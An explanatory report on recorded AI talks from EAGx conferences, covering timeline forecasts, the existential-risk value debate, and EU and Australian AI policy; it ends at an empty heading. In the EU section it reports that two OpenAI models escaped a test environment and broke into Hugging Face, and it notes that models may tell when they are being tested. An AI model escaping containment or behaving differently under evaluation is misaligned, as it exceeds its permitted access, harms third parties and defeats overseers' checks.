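# Recorded talks on AI safety and governance from EAGx conferences

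## What are EAGx conferences, and which of their AI talks can be watched?

EAGx conferences are the regional conferences of the effective altruism movement. People from the local community run them, with money and help from the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), an Oxford-based charity. A typical conference lasts a weekend and has talks, workshops and one-to-one meetings on subjects from charity evaluation and farm animals to pandemics and AI. Many of the talks later appear online.

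Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to find the ways of doing the most good, and to act on them. Its members usually compare problems by how much is at stake, how many people already work on them and how much extra effort would help. Many rank advanced AI near the top. A highly capable system that pursues the wrong goal might cause human extinction or permanently ruin humanity's prospects (an existential risk), and few people were working to prevent this when the movement took it up. Critics have questioned this ranking from early on. Dylan Matthews, a Vox journalist who attended an EA conference at Google in 2015, worried that the attention to existential risk was crowding out the fight against extreme poverty.

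### Who runs them and who pays

The "x" in EAGx means that the conference is community-run, as in TEDx. Local organisers choose the speakers and decide who gets in, according to the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Connect with others dedicated to doing good better*, whereas the Centre's own staff do both for its separate series, EA Global. An EAGx is for people who know the core ideas of effective altruism (EA) and want to learn what to do with them, and most attendees live in the region. EA Global is mostly for people who already act on those ideas, often as their job, and they come from all over the world. The AI sessions at an EAGx therefore reflect what a local team, in Oxford or Berlin for example, thought its attendees needed, which helps to explain why so many of the sessions are introductions and career advice.

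CEA provides most of the money. In the discussion under Fran and Malone's *Upcoming EA conferences in 2025* (2025), Malone, who supports local organisers at CEA, put the cost of an EAGx in 2024–2025 at $70,000 to $280,000, including travel support and organisers' pay. CEA aims for a paid team of four to six people who together spend up to 1,500 hours on the event over four to eight months. Costs depend heavily on local circumstances, and one student organiser who can book a cheap university building may change the projected total by 30%. Most EAGx conferences are free to attend, though the organisers ask attendees to consider donating.

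The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) has changed its published figures for the size of EAGx conferences. In its undated and evidently older guide, *Run an EAGx conference*, CEA describes audiences of 50 to 400 and expects no more than three to six such conferences a year. Its current description, which also covers EA Global, gives a range of several hundred to over a thousand attendees.

### From Oxford in 2016 to the end of 2026

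EA Global came before the EAGx conferences. Staff at the Centre for Effective Altruism recall in *10 Years of EA Global* (2025) that the series began in August 2015 with conferences in California, Oxford and Melbourne, all within a month. By 2016 local organisers were holding their own events in Oxford and Berkeley. EAGxOxford 2016 took place in the university's Examination Schools, and its speakers included the philosopher Derek Parfit.

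In 2020 the format went online as EAGxVirtual, which is easy to confuse with an event CEA ran itself that year. The podcast feed EARadio lists some talks under "EAGxVirtual 2020" and others, from CEA's event, under "Virtual EAG 2020". A conversation on AI governance between Markus Anderljung and Ben Garfinkel comes from CEA's event, so it is not an EAGx talk.

The series then spread, with 2022 conferences in Boston, Oxford, Berlin, Rotterdam and Australia as well as online. Recordings from 2023 come from Cambridge, the Nordic countries, Berlin, India, Australia and Mexico City. Fran and Malone listed six conferences for late August to mid-December 2025 (São Paulo, Berlin, Singapore, Australasia, Amsterdam and India), as many as the older guide had expected in a full year. São Paulo was the first EAGx in a Portuguese-speaking country.

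In November 2026, CEA's calendar listed only two EAGx conferences, EAGxBerlin on 13–15 November and EAGxAustralasia on 27–29 November. Events from earlier in 2026 were no longer listed. The calendar already gave dates for three EA Global conferences in 2027. It also listed EA Summits in December in Paris, Seattle, Boston and Bengaluru.

The main change to EA conferences is the addition of Summits, which CEA introduced in 2024 as short, cheap events for newcomers. The EA Forum's *EA Summits* (2025) describes them as a way to reach places with few ties to the movement. A Summit costs $10,000 to $30,000, so the budget of an expensive EAGx would pay for nine or more. CEA also supervises Summits less closely. The two formats can alternate in the same country. India, for example, had an EAGx in December 2025 and has a Summit in December 2026.

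CEA's schedule for the second half of 2025 did not include EAGxVirtual. The only online conference was EA Connect, on 5–7 December. It looks like a successor to EAGxVirtual, though Fran and Malone do not describe it as one.

These newer events also produce recordings of AI talks, which are easy to mistake for EAGx talks in search results. For example, Evan R. Murphy's *AI Risk: Can We Thread the Needle?* is from the EA Summit in Vancouver in September 2025.

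### From the stage to the public

Filming talks for the public costs money. Two outside production teams recorded the talks at Oxford in 2016. CEA says that audio-visual services, like catering, are a large expense that venues often mark up heavily.

The organisers then review the footage and ask the speaker for permission to publish, which can take months. When readers asked about missing talks from Rotterdam in 2022 and from EAGxVirtual in 2023, CEA replied both times that the organisers still had to process the videos and check with speakers. Attendees cannot freely record talks themselves, because the code of conduct forbids recording others without their permission. Finished videos go on CEA's YouTube channel or sometimes on a local group's channel.

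In 2023 CEA cut costs across its events, and some conferences filmed fewer talks than usual. That year's EA conferences, including EA Global, still produced over 100 recordings. Some of the first in Spanish came from EAGxLatAm in Mexico City. One reader proposed that a few people film the remaining sessions with their phones. A CEA organiser replied that this might take a fair amount of work and produce poor videos that few people would watch. The reader then suggested putting a volunteer with a phone and a tripod in each room, and guessed that even five to ten viewers per talk would justify the effort. The organisers of EAGxVirtual 2024 streamed the event publicly to reach a wider audience.

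Some talks also appear as podcast episodes. EA Talks, formerly EARadio, released its first episode in September 2014 and its latest on 14 May 2023, according to Pod Engine's *EA Talks*. Another feed, EAG Talks, has carried conference recordings since then. Episodes can come out long after the talks were given. Parfit's 2016 lecture reached the podcast in August 2022, and sessions from EAGxAustralia 2022 came out in November 2023.

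Transcripts are rarer and are usually published elsewhere. For example, the podcast entry for a 2021 EA Global talk by Benjamin Todd links to a written version on the website of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. A talk may therefore have a transcript even if its podcast entry doesn't include one.

### The AI sessions that can be confirmed

Most of the sessions in the table come from two listings on the podcast statistics site My Podcast Data, *Explore every episode of EA Talks* and *Explorez tous les épisodes de EAG Talks*. Three have entries elsewhere: Bergal's *Reasons you might think human level AI soon is unlikely*, Sharma's *How could you contribute to the development of safe AGI?* and McDougall and Bloom's *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Alignment* (2023). AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly the same idea as human-level AI. Alignment is the work of making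 AI systems pursue the goals people intend, and mechanistic interpretability is the study of the computations inside a trained model.

| Event | Speaker | Title | Length (min:sec) | Text in the listing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EAGxVirtual 2020 | Asya Bergal | Reasons you might think human level AI soon is unlikely | not given | description, no transcript |
| EAGxOxford 2022 | Rohin Shah | AI Alignment: An Introduction | 52:50 | description, no transcript |
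| EAGxOxford 2022 | Rohin Shah, Lewis Hammond and a third speaker | AI Safety Careers | 52:16 | description, no transcript |
| EAGxOxford 2022 | Lennart Heim, Caroline Jeanmaire | Early-Career Opportunities in AI Governance | 53:50 | description, no transcript |
| EAGxBerlin 2022 | Mrinank Sharma | How could you contribute to the development of safe AGI? | not given | description, no transcript |
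| EAGxVirtual 2022 | Ben Garfinkel | An Introduction to AI Governance | 41:06 | description, no transcript |
| EAGxVirtual 2022 | Olivia Jimenez, Akash Wasil | Getting Started in AI Safety | 40:30 | description, no transcript |
| EAGxVirtual 2022 | Victoria Krakovna | Paradigms of AI alignment: components and enablers | 50:19 | description, no transcript |
| EAGxAustralia 2022 | James Fodor | Everything you wanted to know about AI but were afraid to ask | 10:14 | description, no transcript |
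| EAGxAustralia 2022 | David Quarel | Intro to AI safety (lightning talk) | 10:39 | title only, no transcript |
| EAGxCambridge 2023 | Ben Cottier | The Rising Cost Of AI Training And Its Implications | 24:42 | title only, no transcript |
| EAGxNordics 2023 | Esben Kran | AI Safety Research Outside the Hubs | 46:04 | title only, no transcript |
| EAGxNordics 2023 | Joel Pyykkö | Exploring emotions & cooperation in artificial agents | 24:30 | title only, no transcript |
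| EAGxBerlin 2023 | Callum McDougall, Joseph Bloom | Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Alignment | about 51:00 | description, no transcript |

Judging by their titles or descriptions, ten of the fourteen talks introduce the field or give advice on how to enter it. Shah's talk is described as an argument that runs from philosophy to current practice, and Krakovna's as an overview of research directions, but even these two serve people who are new to the field.

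Several talks are only partly about AI. David Manheim's *Biosecurity policy in the age of AGI risk*, from EAGxVirtual 2022, is mainly about biological threats. Kristian Rönn's talk at EAGxNordics 2024 treats AI as one danger alongside nuclear war and climate change. Other titles don't show whether a talk covers AI. At EAGxCambridge 2023, the hosts of the podcast Hear This Idea interviewed the futurist Anders Sandberg in a session titled "Exploratory Engineering, Value Diversity, and Grand Futures". According to the description, they discussed AI risk and whether language models are close to general intelligence. David Krueger's session at the same conference is titled "Fireside Chat" and has no description.

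Some descriptions contain mistakes. The heading for *AI Safety Careers* lists Kuhan Jeyapragasan as the third speaker, but the text below it lists Jamie Bernardi. Haydn Belfield's EA Global talk on competition law and AI has the description of a different talk, about a COVID vaccine. Descriptions are good evidence of what speakers planned to cover, but weaker evidence of what they said.

Several events have no confirmed AI recording. My Podcast Data shows two talks from EAGxOxford 2016, Parfit's on the ethics of creating people and Owen Cotton-Barratt's keynote on how to find the best ways to help. Neither is about AI, but the list shows only part of the feed's 607 episodes. The EAG Talks list is also partial. It has no sessions from EAGxVirtual 2023 or 2024, and its latest entry is from October 2024, so it doesn't show whether AI talks from the 2025 and 2026 conferences are online.

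Such a gap can be misleading, as it is for EAGxBerlin 2023. The EAG Talks list on My Podcast Data has four recordings from that conference, none with AI in its title. But another podcast directory includes the session by McDougall and Bloom, which was released on 11 November 2023, the same date as those four.

### Why the recordings are a skewed sample

The number of recordings from an EAGx conference is a poor guide to how much it focused on AI. The EA Talks entries include 27 recordings from EAGxOxford 2022 and 18 from EAGxVirtual 2022, but only six of those 45, or about one in eight, are in the table.

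That figure is weak evidence because several decisions affect which talks on the programme reach the podcast. When money is short, the organisers must choose which rooms to film, and they are likely to favour well-known speakers and talks of general interest over small technical sessions. Speakers can then decline to have their talk published. Someone who works for a government or an AI company may have more reason to decline than someone who gives a standard introduction, which would skew the published AI talks towards beginners' material. Nobody appears to have measured either effect.

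Outsiders also struggle to work out what is missing, because the agenda is in Swapcard, the conference app, which opens to accepted applicants only a week or two before the event. Much of an EAGx takes place off stage. CEA encourages attendees to book one-to-one meetings through the app, and these conversations, such as a student asking an alignment researcher about jobs, don't appear on YouTube.

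## What do the talks say about AI risk, and how have their claims held up?

Asya Bergal's talk at EAGxVirtual 2020, *Reasons you might think human-level AI is unlikely to happen soon*, is the easiest to check because it has a full transcript. Bergal worked at AI Impacts, a research group that studies when advanced AI might arrive and what would follow. She asked whether the chance of human-level AI by 2040 was below 5%. The talk is less sceptical than its title suggests. Bergal examined three reasons other people give for doubt and found none decisive. She declined to answer the 5% question herself because her view still swung widely with each new piece of evidence.

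If human-level AI were very unlikely before 2040, Bergal said, effective altruists could put more effort into building a broad movement and send fewer technical people into machine learning. Safety researchers could work on foundations, and there would be more time to reform institutions. She also worried that if the movement kept announcing that human-level AI was close and it failed to arrive, people might not listen when the danger was real.

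Six years later, 5% looks much too low, even by a relatively cautious forecaster's estimates. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) records a discussion between Ege Erdil and Daniel Kokotajlo. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040, so he gives about even odds that a milestone at least as demanding as human-level AI will be reached within Bergal's 20 years. He puts the chance of an intelligence explosion that yields AI more competent than any human expert before 2029 at about 20%, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

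These are forecasts, and nobody can yet check a claim about 2040, but the evidence since 2020 bears on each of the three reasons.

### Do experts think human-level AI is far off?

Bergal started with a survey of machine-learning researchers, led by Katja Grace of AI Impacts. Respondents gave human-level machine intelligence more than a 5% chance within 20 years, which counts against the sceptics. But their answers depended heavily on the wording. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, yet respondents gave low odds to the automation of all jobs within 50 years, which is hard to reconcile with their first answer.

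She then turned to surveys on how much of the distance to human-level AI the field has already covered. The economist Robin Hanson asked a version of this question to people with at least 20 years in their subfields, and they typically answered 5–10% in the past 20 years. Bergal reported that a simple extrapolation puts human-level AI 300 to 400 years away. (At 5% every 20 years, the whole distance would take 400 years, and at 10% it would take 200, so her range fits the lower answers.) Grace's team asked a similar question to a group that included newer researchers, and the answers implied about 36 years. Among those with 20 years' experience, the figure was about 140.

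Bergal attributed the gap to AI progress being slow for much of those 20 years and then speeding up. Extrapolating from the whole period gives an estimate of centuries, while using only the last five years gives decades. She concluded that expert surveys deserve little weight, though she thought them a reasonable starting point for someone who knows nothing about a field.

The shorter extrapolation has done better so far. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that includes Kokotajlo, now expects a drastic change within about a year. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predict in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By this they mean, roughly, that a company would rather have only AI researchers than the world's best human researchers without AI. They also give a 35–65% chance that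 AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

The group's forecasts moved a lot during 2026, which bears on how much weight to give them. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo moved his median date for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported only slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. The large change came less than three months later.

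A new estimate from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, prompted it. METR judged that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the acceleration due to AI. This is a weak basis for such a precise date. METR said it would not be surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times the historical rate. Lifland and colleagues published quickly and warned of possible modelling errors, though they doubted any would overturn the main conclusion. Bergal's distrust of expert opinion applies to this small group too. Erdil's estimate is stronger evidence against the 5% figure, because it is also far above 5% even though Erdil disagrees with the group about the next few years.

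### Will the growth of compute run out?

Bergal thought the question about compute was the most important of her three and the easiest to make progress on. OpenAI had found that the compute used in the largest training runs grew about 11.5-fold a year between 2012 and 2018. Bergal asked what had driven this growth and whether it could last.

Better chips explained only part of the growth in computing used to train AI models. Researchers first trained models on ordinary processors, whose performance per dollar rose about 1.4-fold a year until around 2008 and about 1.1-fold a year after that. They then moved to graphics processors (GPUs), which Nvidia estimated were 35 times better for at least one task. Bergal estimated that performance per dollar for this newer hardware rose about 1.2-fold a year from 2012 to 2016 and between 1.5-fold and 3-fold a year from 2016 to 2020, as companies designed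 chips for deep learning. The largest factor was higher spending, with researchers who had trained on one to eight GPUs using hundreds by about 2018.

Spending can't grow that fast for long. Bergal put the cost of the largest 2018 experiment at about $10 million and assumed that serious government interest might support spending of $200 billion, around 1% of US GDP. Growing 11.5-fold a year, spending would increase by that factor of 20,000 in four years, so she said that spending alone could sustain the trend only until 2022. If chips also improved 3-fold every year, spending would need to grow only about 3.8-fold a year and could sustain the trend until about 2025.

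She therefore guessed that compute growth would slow, and it did. If the old trend had continued to 2026, the largest training run would have used roughly 300 million times as much compute as in 2018. Even if chips had improved 3-fold every year, that run would have cost more than $400 billion, far more than any company has spent on training one model.

But the sceptics' argument also depends on AI progress slowing when compute growth does. Bergal left this open, suggesting that better algorithms might make up the difference. METR's estimate for Anthropic points to faster progress, so on present evidence she was right to be cautious and the sceptics' inference was wrong.

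Part of the reason may be that AI systems now help to write the code and run the experiments that produce better AI systems, a feedback loop that the talk barely discussed. In the question session, Bergal said she wanted data on which parts of the AI supply chain would be automated, and how fast. Forecasters have since begun to use such data. The method that Lifland and colleagues preferred in August starts from "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at leading AI companies. They subtract one from this factor, estimate how quickly the result doubles, and extrapolate to the level of an automated coder. For example, if engineers now work 1.5 times as fast as they would without AI, the next three doublings would bring them to 2, 3 and 5 times as fast.

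Ben Cottier returned to the economics of compute at EAGxCambridge 2023, in the talk "The Rising Cost Of AI Training And Its Implications". Bergman's *EAG Talks* gives only the title and a link to the video, not Cottier's figures or the implications he drew. The title raises a distinction that matters for Bergal's argument, between the cost of training the most advanced model, which can keep rising, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of performance, which falls as chips and algorithms improve. A company at the frontier spends those savings, and more, on a stronger model. Rising training costs are therefore poor evidence that AI progress is about to stop, though they limit how many organisations can afford to compete at the frontier.

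### Can current methods get there?

Bergal's last reason was that deep learning, the training of large neural networks on data, might not be enough. She distinguished the claim that it cannot reach human level at all from the claim that it could, but that doing so will be too difficult or expensive in practice.

For the claim that it can't, she drew on work she had helped with at her employer, AI Impacts. *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence* collects published arguments without ranking them. Several come from the psychologist Gary Marcus, who argued in 2018 that deep learning needs too much data, cannot inherently tell causes from correlations, and has no natural way to handle nested structures such as those of language. Other critics wrote that neural networks are bad at combining familiar concepts in new ways, or at using common sense in unfamiliar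 situations. There are also arguments from history. The roboticist Rodney Brooks pointed out that physicists took 99 years to observe the gravitational waves Einstein had predicted, and he suspected that human-level AI would take hundreds of years.

Bergal said she lacked the technical expertise to judge these arguments, but saw too little evidence to call deep learning fundamentally insufficient. She expected the question to be much clearer in five years.

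Developments since then have mostly gone against the critics. AI Impacts cited open-ended question answering and the effective control of a robot arm as examples of tasks that researchers had set decades earlier and still not solved. Language models now answer open-ended questions for a very large number of people. Robotics has progressed more slowly, but Patel reports that Erdil expects AI to control robots in simple physical tasks, such as folding laundry, at roughly human speed by next year. This doesn't refute every item on the list. Critics can still say that today's models need far more data than a child does, but that doesn't prevent models from reaching human-level performance if developers can obtain the data.

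One objection about learning has survived in a different form. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, Patel (2026) says that current models lack basic learning capabilities and that this makes them less productive at work. He thinks it naive to conclude that a system such as GPT-6 can already automate all white-collar jobs. Yet he believes that researchers will close this gap soon and expects superintelligence by 2030, whereas the sceptics in Bergal's talk treated such gaps as reasons to expect a long wait.

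Bergal's practical version of the objection was that investors might automate the few tasks that suit neural networks, find the rest too hard and stop funding the work. The usual example was self-driving cars, which took much longer than their developers had promised. She replied that the timeline depends on whether developers must automate jobs one at a time, which would put human-level AI a long way off, or can first build a fairly general system that could then do much of the remaining work.

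Events since then fit the second picture better, because one model can now write software, summarise a contract and tutor a student, while people still hold most of the jobs involved. The AI Futures Project's forecasts start with the automation of AI research, which the project expects to speed up the automation of everything else. Bergal did not discuss this step. If AI researchers prove unusually hard to replace, those forecasts will be too early.

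Bergal also proposed a test for anyone who expects steady progress without a sudden jump. On that view, human-level AI within 20 years would require steep exponential growth in measures such as AI's economic value, and not seeing such growth would be a reason to expect a longer wait. By August 2026, Lifland and colleagues were using revenue as one way to forecast automated coding.

Three other EAGx speakers spoke on related topics, in sessions for which the podcast listing gives only a title or a brief description. At EAGxAustralia 2022, James Fodor, then a regular speaker at Australian events, introduced newcomers to neural networks, Bayesian methods and reinforcement learning (training by reward). He also gave a lightning talk on the similarities and differences between human and machine learning. David Quarel gave a short introduction to AI safety and another talk summarising the state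 of the art in AI. Anders Sandberg's live interview at EAGxCambridge 2023 touched on language models and whole brain emulation (reproducing a brain in software), but Bergman lists only the topics, not Sandberg's views.

### Would human-level AI be an existential risk?

Someone can accept every short forecast above and still think that AI will be safe. Ryan Kidd and James Fodor discussed this at EAGxAustralia 2023 in *Is AI an existential risk?* (Kidd and Fodor, 2023). The session's description consists of their biographies. It describes Kidd, who co-directed a training programme for alignment researchers, as "deeply concerned" about existential risk in the near term. Fodor's biography lists degrees in physics, economics and neuroscience but doesn't state his view on AI, so it is not evidence that he argued the sceptical side.

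Erdil and Kokotajlo's disagreement on the same subject is better documented. Patel describes one crux as how well future AI systems would treat people once those systems far exceed humanity in numbers and cognitive power. Current systems generally seem fairly nice, and the two differ over how much that matters. This good behaviour is reassuring if it carries over as systems become more capable, but much less so if it depends partly on people still being able to check the systems' work and retrain them. Observing current models more closely would not fully settle this, since the worry is about what happens when people no longer have that control.

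Bergal took the danger seriously in 2020, although she was unsure when advanced AI would arrive. She said in response to a question that AI below human level could also transform society, but that the risks from superhuman agents were among the most neglected and the most likely to be existentially bad. When asked whether donors should wait until timelines became clearer, she said no, because early safety work can guide later work and help the movement grow.

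Bergman's list also includes a talk in which David Krueger critically examines how effective altruism had approached AI safety. He gave that talk at EA Global in London, and it may not reflect what he said in his fireside chat at EAGxCambridge 2023.

### How much is it worth to reduce the risk?

David Thorstad's talk at EAGxCambridge 2023 challenged a different part of the case for AI safety. The listing gives only the title, "Existential Risk Pessimism And The Time Of Perils", but Thorstad has a paper of the same name. The paper addresses a common argument in effective altruism that because the risk of extinction is high and the future could be vast, even a small reduction in risk has enormous value. Thorstad objects that if the risk is high and stays high, humanity probably won't last long enough to have a vast future.

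A simple model makes this precise. Suppose that each century carries the same extinction risk r, and that each century humanity survives is worth v. The expected value of the future is then v(1 − r) + v(1 − r)² + …, which adds up to v(1 − r)/r. If a safety programme cuts this century's risk by a fraction f without changing the risk in later centuries, the chance of surviving this century rises by f × r. Survival is worth v/r, counting this century and the expected value of all later ones. The programme therefore gains (f × r) × (v/r) = f × v, because r cancels.

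If the risk is 20% per century, a programme that removes a tenth of this century's risk lowers it to 18%. A humanity that survives the century can expect five centuries' worth of value, or 5v, where v is the value of one century. The programme therefore raises the future's expected value from 0.8 × 5v = 4v to 0.82 × 5v = 4.1v, a gain of a tenth of one century's value. The gain would be the same with a risk of 2% per century, because the expected future would be ten times as long but the programme would remove only a tenth as much risk. Even eliminating all of this century's risk would gain only v.

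That is still a lot of good, since v covers the lives of everyone in a century. But it is far less than the astronomical figures people often use to rank existential risk above poverty or disease.

The usual reply is that r isn't constant. On this view, humanity is in a "time of perils": it has dangerous technologies but not yet the means to control them. If it gets through, the risk will drop and stay low. In the same model, this drop changes the result greatly. The table gives the value of cutting this century's risk from 20% to 18%, for different lengths of the dangerous period (counting this century) and different levels of risk afterwards.

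| Risk per century afterwards | Perils last 1 century | Perils last 10 centuries | Perils last 20 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% (no drop) | 0.1v | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| 1% | 2v | 0.36v | 0.13v |
| 0.1% | 20v | 2.8v | 0.39v |

Thorstad answers that the reply needs both a short period of danger and a very large drop in risk. To get from a tenth of a century's value to 20 centuries' worth, the risk has to fall 200-fold by the next century and stay there. Thorstad says the usual arguments, which appeal to economic growth, the settlement of other planets or growing human wisdom, don't establish either condition. Each might lower the risk somewhat. A colony on Mars would protect humanity from an asteroid that hit Earth, but a hostile superintelligence could presumably reach Mars too.

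People who work on AI safety could reply more specifically that a superintelligent AI that reliably did what people wanted might guard against engineered pandemics, war and other dangerous AI, perhaps within decades. If so, the time of perils would be short, and making that AI safe would be worth about as much as advocates of the work believe. The forecasts from 2026 make this timing more plausible than it was when Thorstad spoke. But the reply also assumes that such a system would keep the risk near 0.1% in every later century. The forecasts don't support that assumption, and the large numbers in the table depend on it.

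## How did the policy questions differ from region to region?

People who want to reduce AI risk have to decide what they can do from where they live. The European Union has rules that bind the largest AI developers, so people there can help shape or enforce those rules. Australia had no such law in 2023 and no leading AI company, and people there first had to ask whether their country had any influence. In the Nordic countries, one EAGx session on AI was about doing research away from the field's main centres.

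Most of these sessions survive only as a title or short description, so the laws are much better documented than the speakers' arguments.

### Europe: rules for general-purpose AI

EAGxVirtual streamed the most specific session on European policy, an hour of lectures, on 16 November 2024. The programme entry, *Sebastian Lodemann Memorial Lectures on Regulating General Purpose AI Systems (GPAIS)* (2024), gives only the three speakers' subjects. Claire Boine was to give an overview of the rules, Céline Castets-Renard to discuss the EU's code of practice, and Richard Mallah to talk about a missing element in regulation, which the entry doesn't identify. Experts were still drafting the code at the time.

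General-purpose AI models, such as large language models, are hard to fit into ordinary product law. Regulators usually judge a product by its intended use, but the developer of a language model can't foresee everything that customers will do with it. The EU AI Act therefore requires every developer of a general-purpose model to provide technical documentation and have a copyright policy. Developers whose models pose a "systemic risk" must also assess and reduce that risk.

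In *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk given outside the EAGx series, Campos (2025) put the threshold for the stricter duties at 10^25 calculations in training, roughly the scale of GPT-4. Siméon Campos, the founder of SaferAI, which advises governments and companies on risk management, reported that some of the experts who led the drafting wanted to raise the threshold tenfold so that the regulator could concentrate on fewer models. Either threshold will become a worse guide to danger as algorithms improve, because a dangerous model could eventually require fewer calculations to train.

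The code of practice explains how developers can meet their duties. Signing is voluntary, but a developer that doesn't sign must show compliance in some other way. By August 2025 the signatories included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, but not Meta.

Under the code's safety chapter, a developer first identifies how its model could cause large-scale harm. The developer must always consider four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; harmful manipulation; and loss of human control over AI. It then writes concrete scenarios, tests the model and estimates the risk. If the risk exceeds the level the developer has defined as acceptable, it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before releasing the model. It must also protect the model from theft by non-state attackers, including its own employees. Campos expected some companies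 to need until after mid-2026 to achieve this.

Campos thought the scenarios and estimates would change company practice most. Companies had been choosing for themselves which dangers to test for, and they rarely published a scenario that outsiders could criticise. The code accepts rough estimates, such as a 1% to 10% chance that someone uses a developer's model to kill more than a thousand people. Campos expected governments to see such figures but doubted the public would. The estimates also depend on tests that become less informative if a model can tell it is being tested.

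Some of the code's requirements still need interpretation. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) mostly covers one measure, which requires developers to assign four kinds of responsibility for risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. It gives a detailed checklist because this part of the commitment most needed clarification.

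Developers' duties under the Act began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission gained the power to enforce them only a year later. Gao (2026) explained to Chinese readers in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* that the Commission's AI Office can now demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and impose fines. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, put the maximum fine at 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so the limit for a large company is 3% of its turnover.

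Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026. It asked developers of systemic-risk models extra questions. The office has also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

Its capacity is a bigger worry than its legal powers. The evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. Officials can make little use of their power to demand documents if they don't know there is something to ask about.

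Other parts of the Act are further behind. Gao reports that the EU has postponed its rules for high-risk uses of AI until December 2027, or until August 2028 if the AI is part of a regulated product. National authorities will do much of the enforcement, and by March 2026 only eight member states had told the Commission which office to contact.

EAGx sessions in Europe itself covered these rules much less. Heim and Jeanmaire's session on AI governance at EAGxOxford 2022 gave careers advice. At EAGxBerlin 2023, Jasmin Kaur spoke about policy tools and how non-profits can influence them. According to Bergman, the talk was about preparing for pandemics, with the UK as the main example.

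### Australia: what can a country without AI giants do?

The keynote panel at EAGxAustralia 2023, *Effective policy in Australia*, lasted an hour and a half. It included Andrew Leigh, then an assistant minister whose responsibilities included competition and charities; Bidda Jones, an animal welfare strategist; Marianne Hanson, a scholar of arms control; and Greg Sadler, who runs the charity Good Ancestors Policy. The panel's description consists of their biographies, and only Sadler's mentions AI safety, in a list that also includes food security and pandemics. The panel was therefore about policy in general, and AI was at most one of several subjects.

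Chelsea Liang and Krystal Ha's talk on policy careers at the same conference was also general. They covered how to judge whether policy work suits you, what the daily work is like in different organisations, and ways to have an effect. Liang worked on pandemic preparedness at Good Ancestors, and Ha had co-founded Policy Foundry, which writes proposals for advocates. The talk's description doesn't mention AI, though much of the advice would presumably help people who want to work on AI policy.

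In *AI policy & governance in Australia*, Saeri summarised a separate meeting where Australians connected to effective altruism held their first discussion of what the country would face in a world with advanced AI. One worry was that Australia, which has a lot of knowledge work and less technological capacity than similar countries, might lose jobs and tax revenue to foreign AI products without developing its own. A reader added that education, one of Australia's largest exports, might be especially exposed.

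The participants disagreed about whether Australian policy mattered to the larger risks. If a few foreign companies and governments will decide how advanced AI turns out, an Australian who wants the most impact might do better to work on international policy or in one of those countries. Others pointed to arms control, where Australians had been influential without having the weapons. The International Campaign to Abolish Nuclear Weapons began in Australia, and Hanson, from the 2023 panel, co-founded it. The Australia Group coordinates controls on exports that could help someone make chemical or biological weapons.

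These precedents support limited optimism. The nuclear campaign helped bring about a treaty, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it. The Australia Group has more practical effect because its members control the goods a weapons programme needs. Australia doesn't make the most advanced AI chips or models, so it can't restrict their supply in the same way.

Australian policymakers were then concentrating on robotics, automation and competition rather than catastrophic risks. The group also discussed whether advocates should work on those three subjects first to build credibility or raise catastrophic risks immediately. Saeri's notes record reactions that the group didn't rank, so the notes are better evidence of which questions people asked than of what they thought most important.

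Good Ancestors raised the larger dangers immediately. In October 2023 it made a submission to a New South Wales inquiry into AI, and Sadler was a spokesperson for an open letter urging the federal government to act on AI safety. In September 2024, Sadler helped run a workshop in Sydney, *Help Shape Australia's AI Laws*, where participants could write their own submissions to a government consultation. The charity argued that governments should adopt specific measures against misuse, and fund safety institutes and research to address the causes of both misuse and loss of control. It compared this with aviation safety, where it considers Australia a world leader.

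That consultation concerned ten mandatory "guardrails" for high-risk AI. Gradient Institute's *Australian Government releases mandatory AI guardrails paper and voluntary AI safety standard* describes them as covering the whole life of a system. According to Good Ancestors' *Mandatory Guardrails*, the government's paper acknowledged that AI could cause catastrophic harm and discussed loss of control. By then, officials were at least considering the dangers that Saeri's group had found missing from Australian policy.

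Good Ancestors also made an economic argument. Its *Pre-Budget Submission 2025-26* (2025) proposed an Australian AI Safety Institute, arguing that it would reduce the risks of advanced AI, reassure a worried public and so speed up adoption. The submission put the possible value of AI adoption at $45 billion to $600 billion a year by 2030. The top of that range is about 13 times the bottom, so it is little help in estimating what an institute would be worth. The argument also assumes that public distrust is an important obstacle to adoption, and that a government institute would reduce that distrust.

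The Gradient Institute, an Australian organisation that works on responsible AI, had proposed that existing laws and regulators deal with particular uses of AI, such as lending or medicine, while Australia helps to lead a global response to the safety risks of the most capable models. This avoids a weakness of regulating only by use, since a highly capable model may be dangerous before anyone has chosen an application for it.

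### What Australia has decided since

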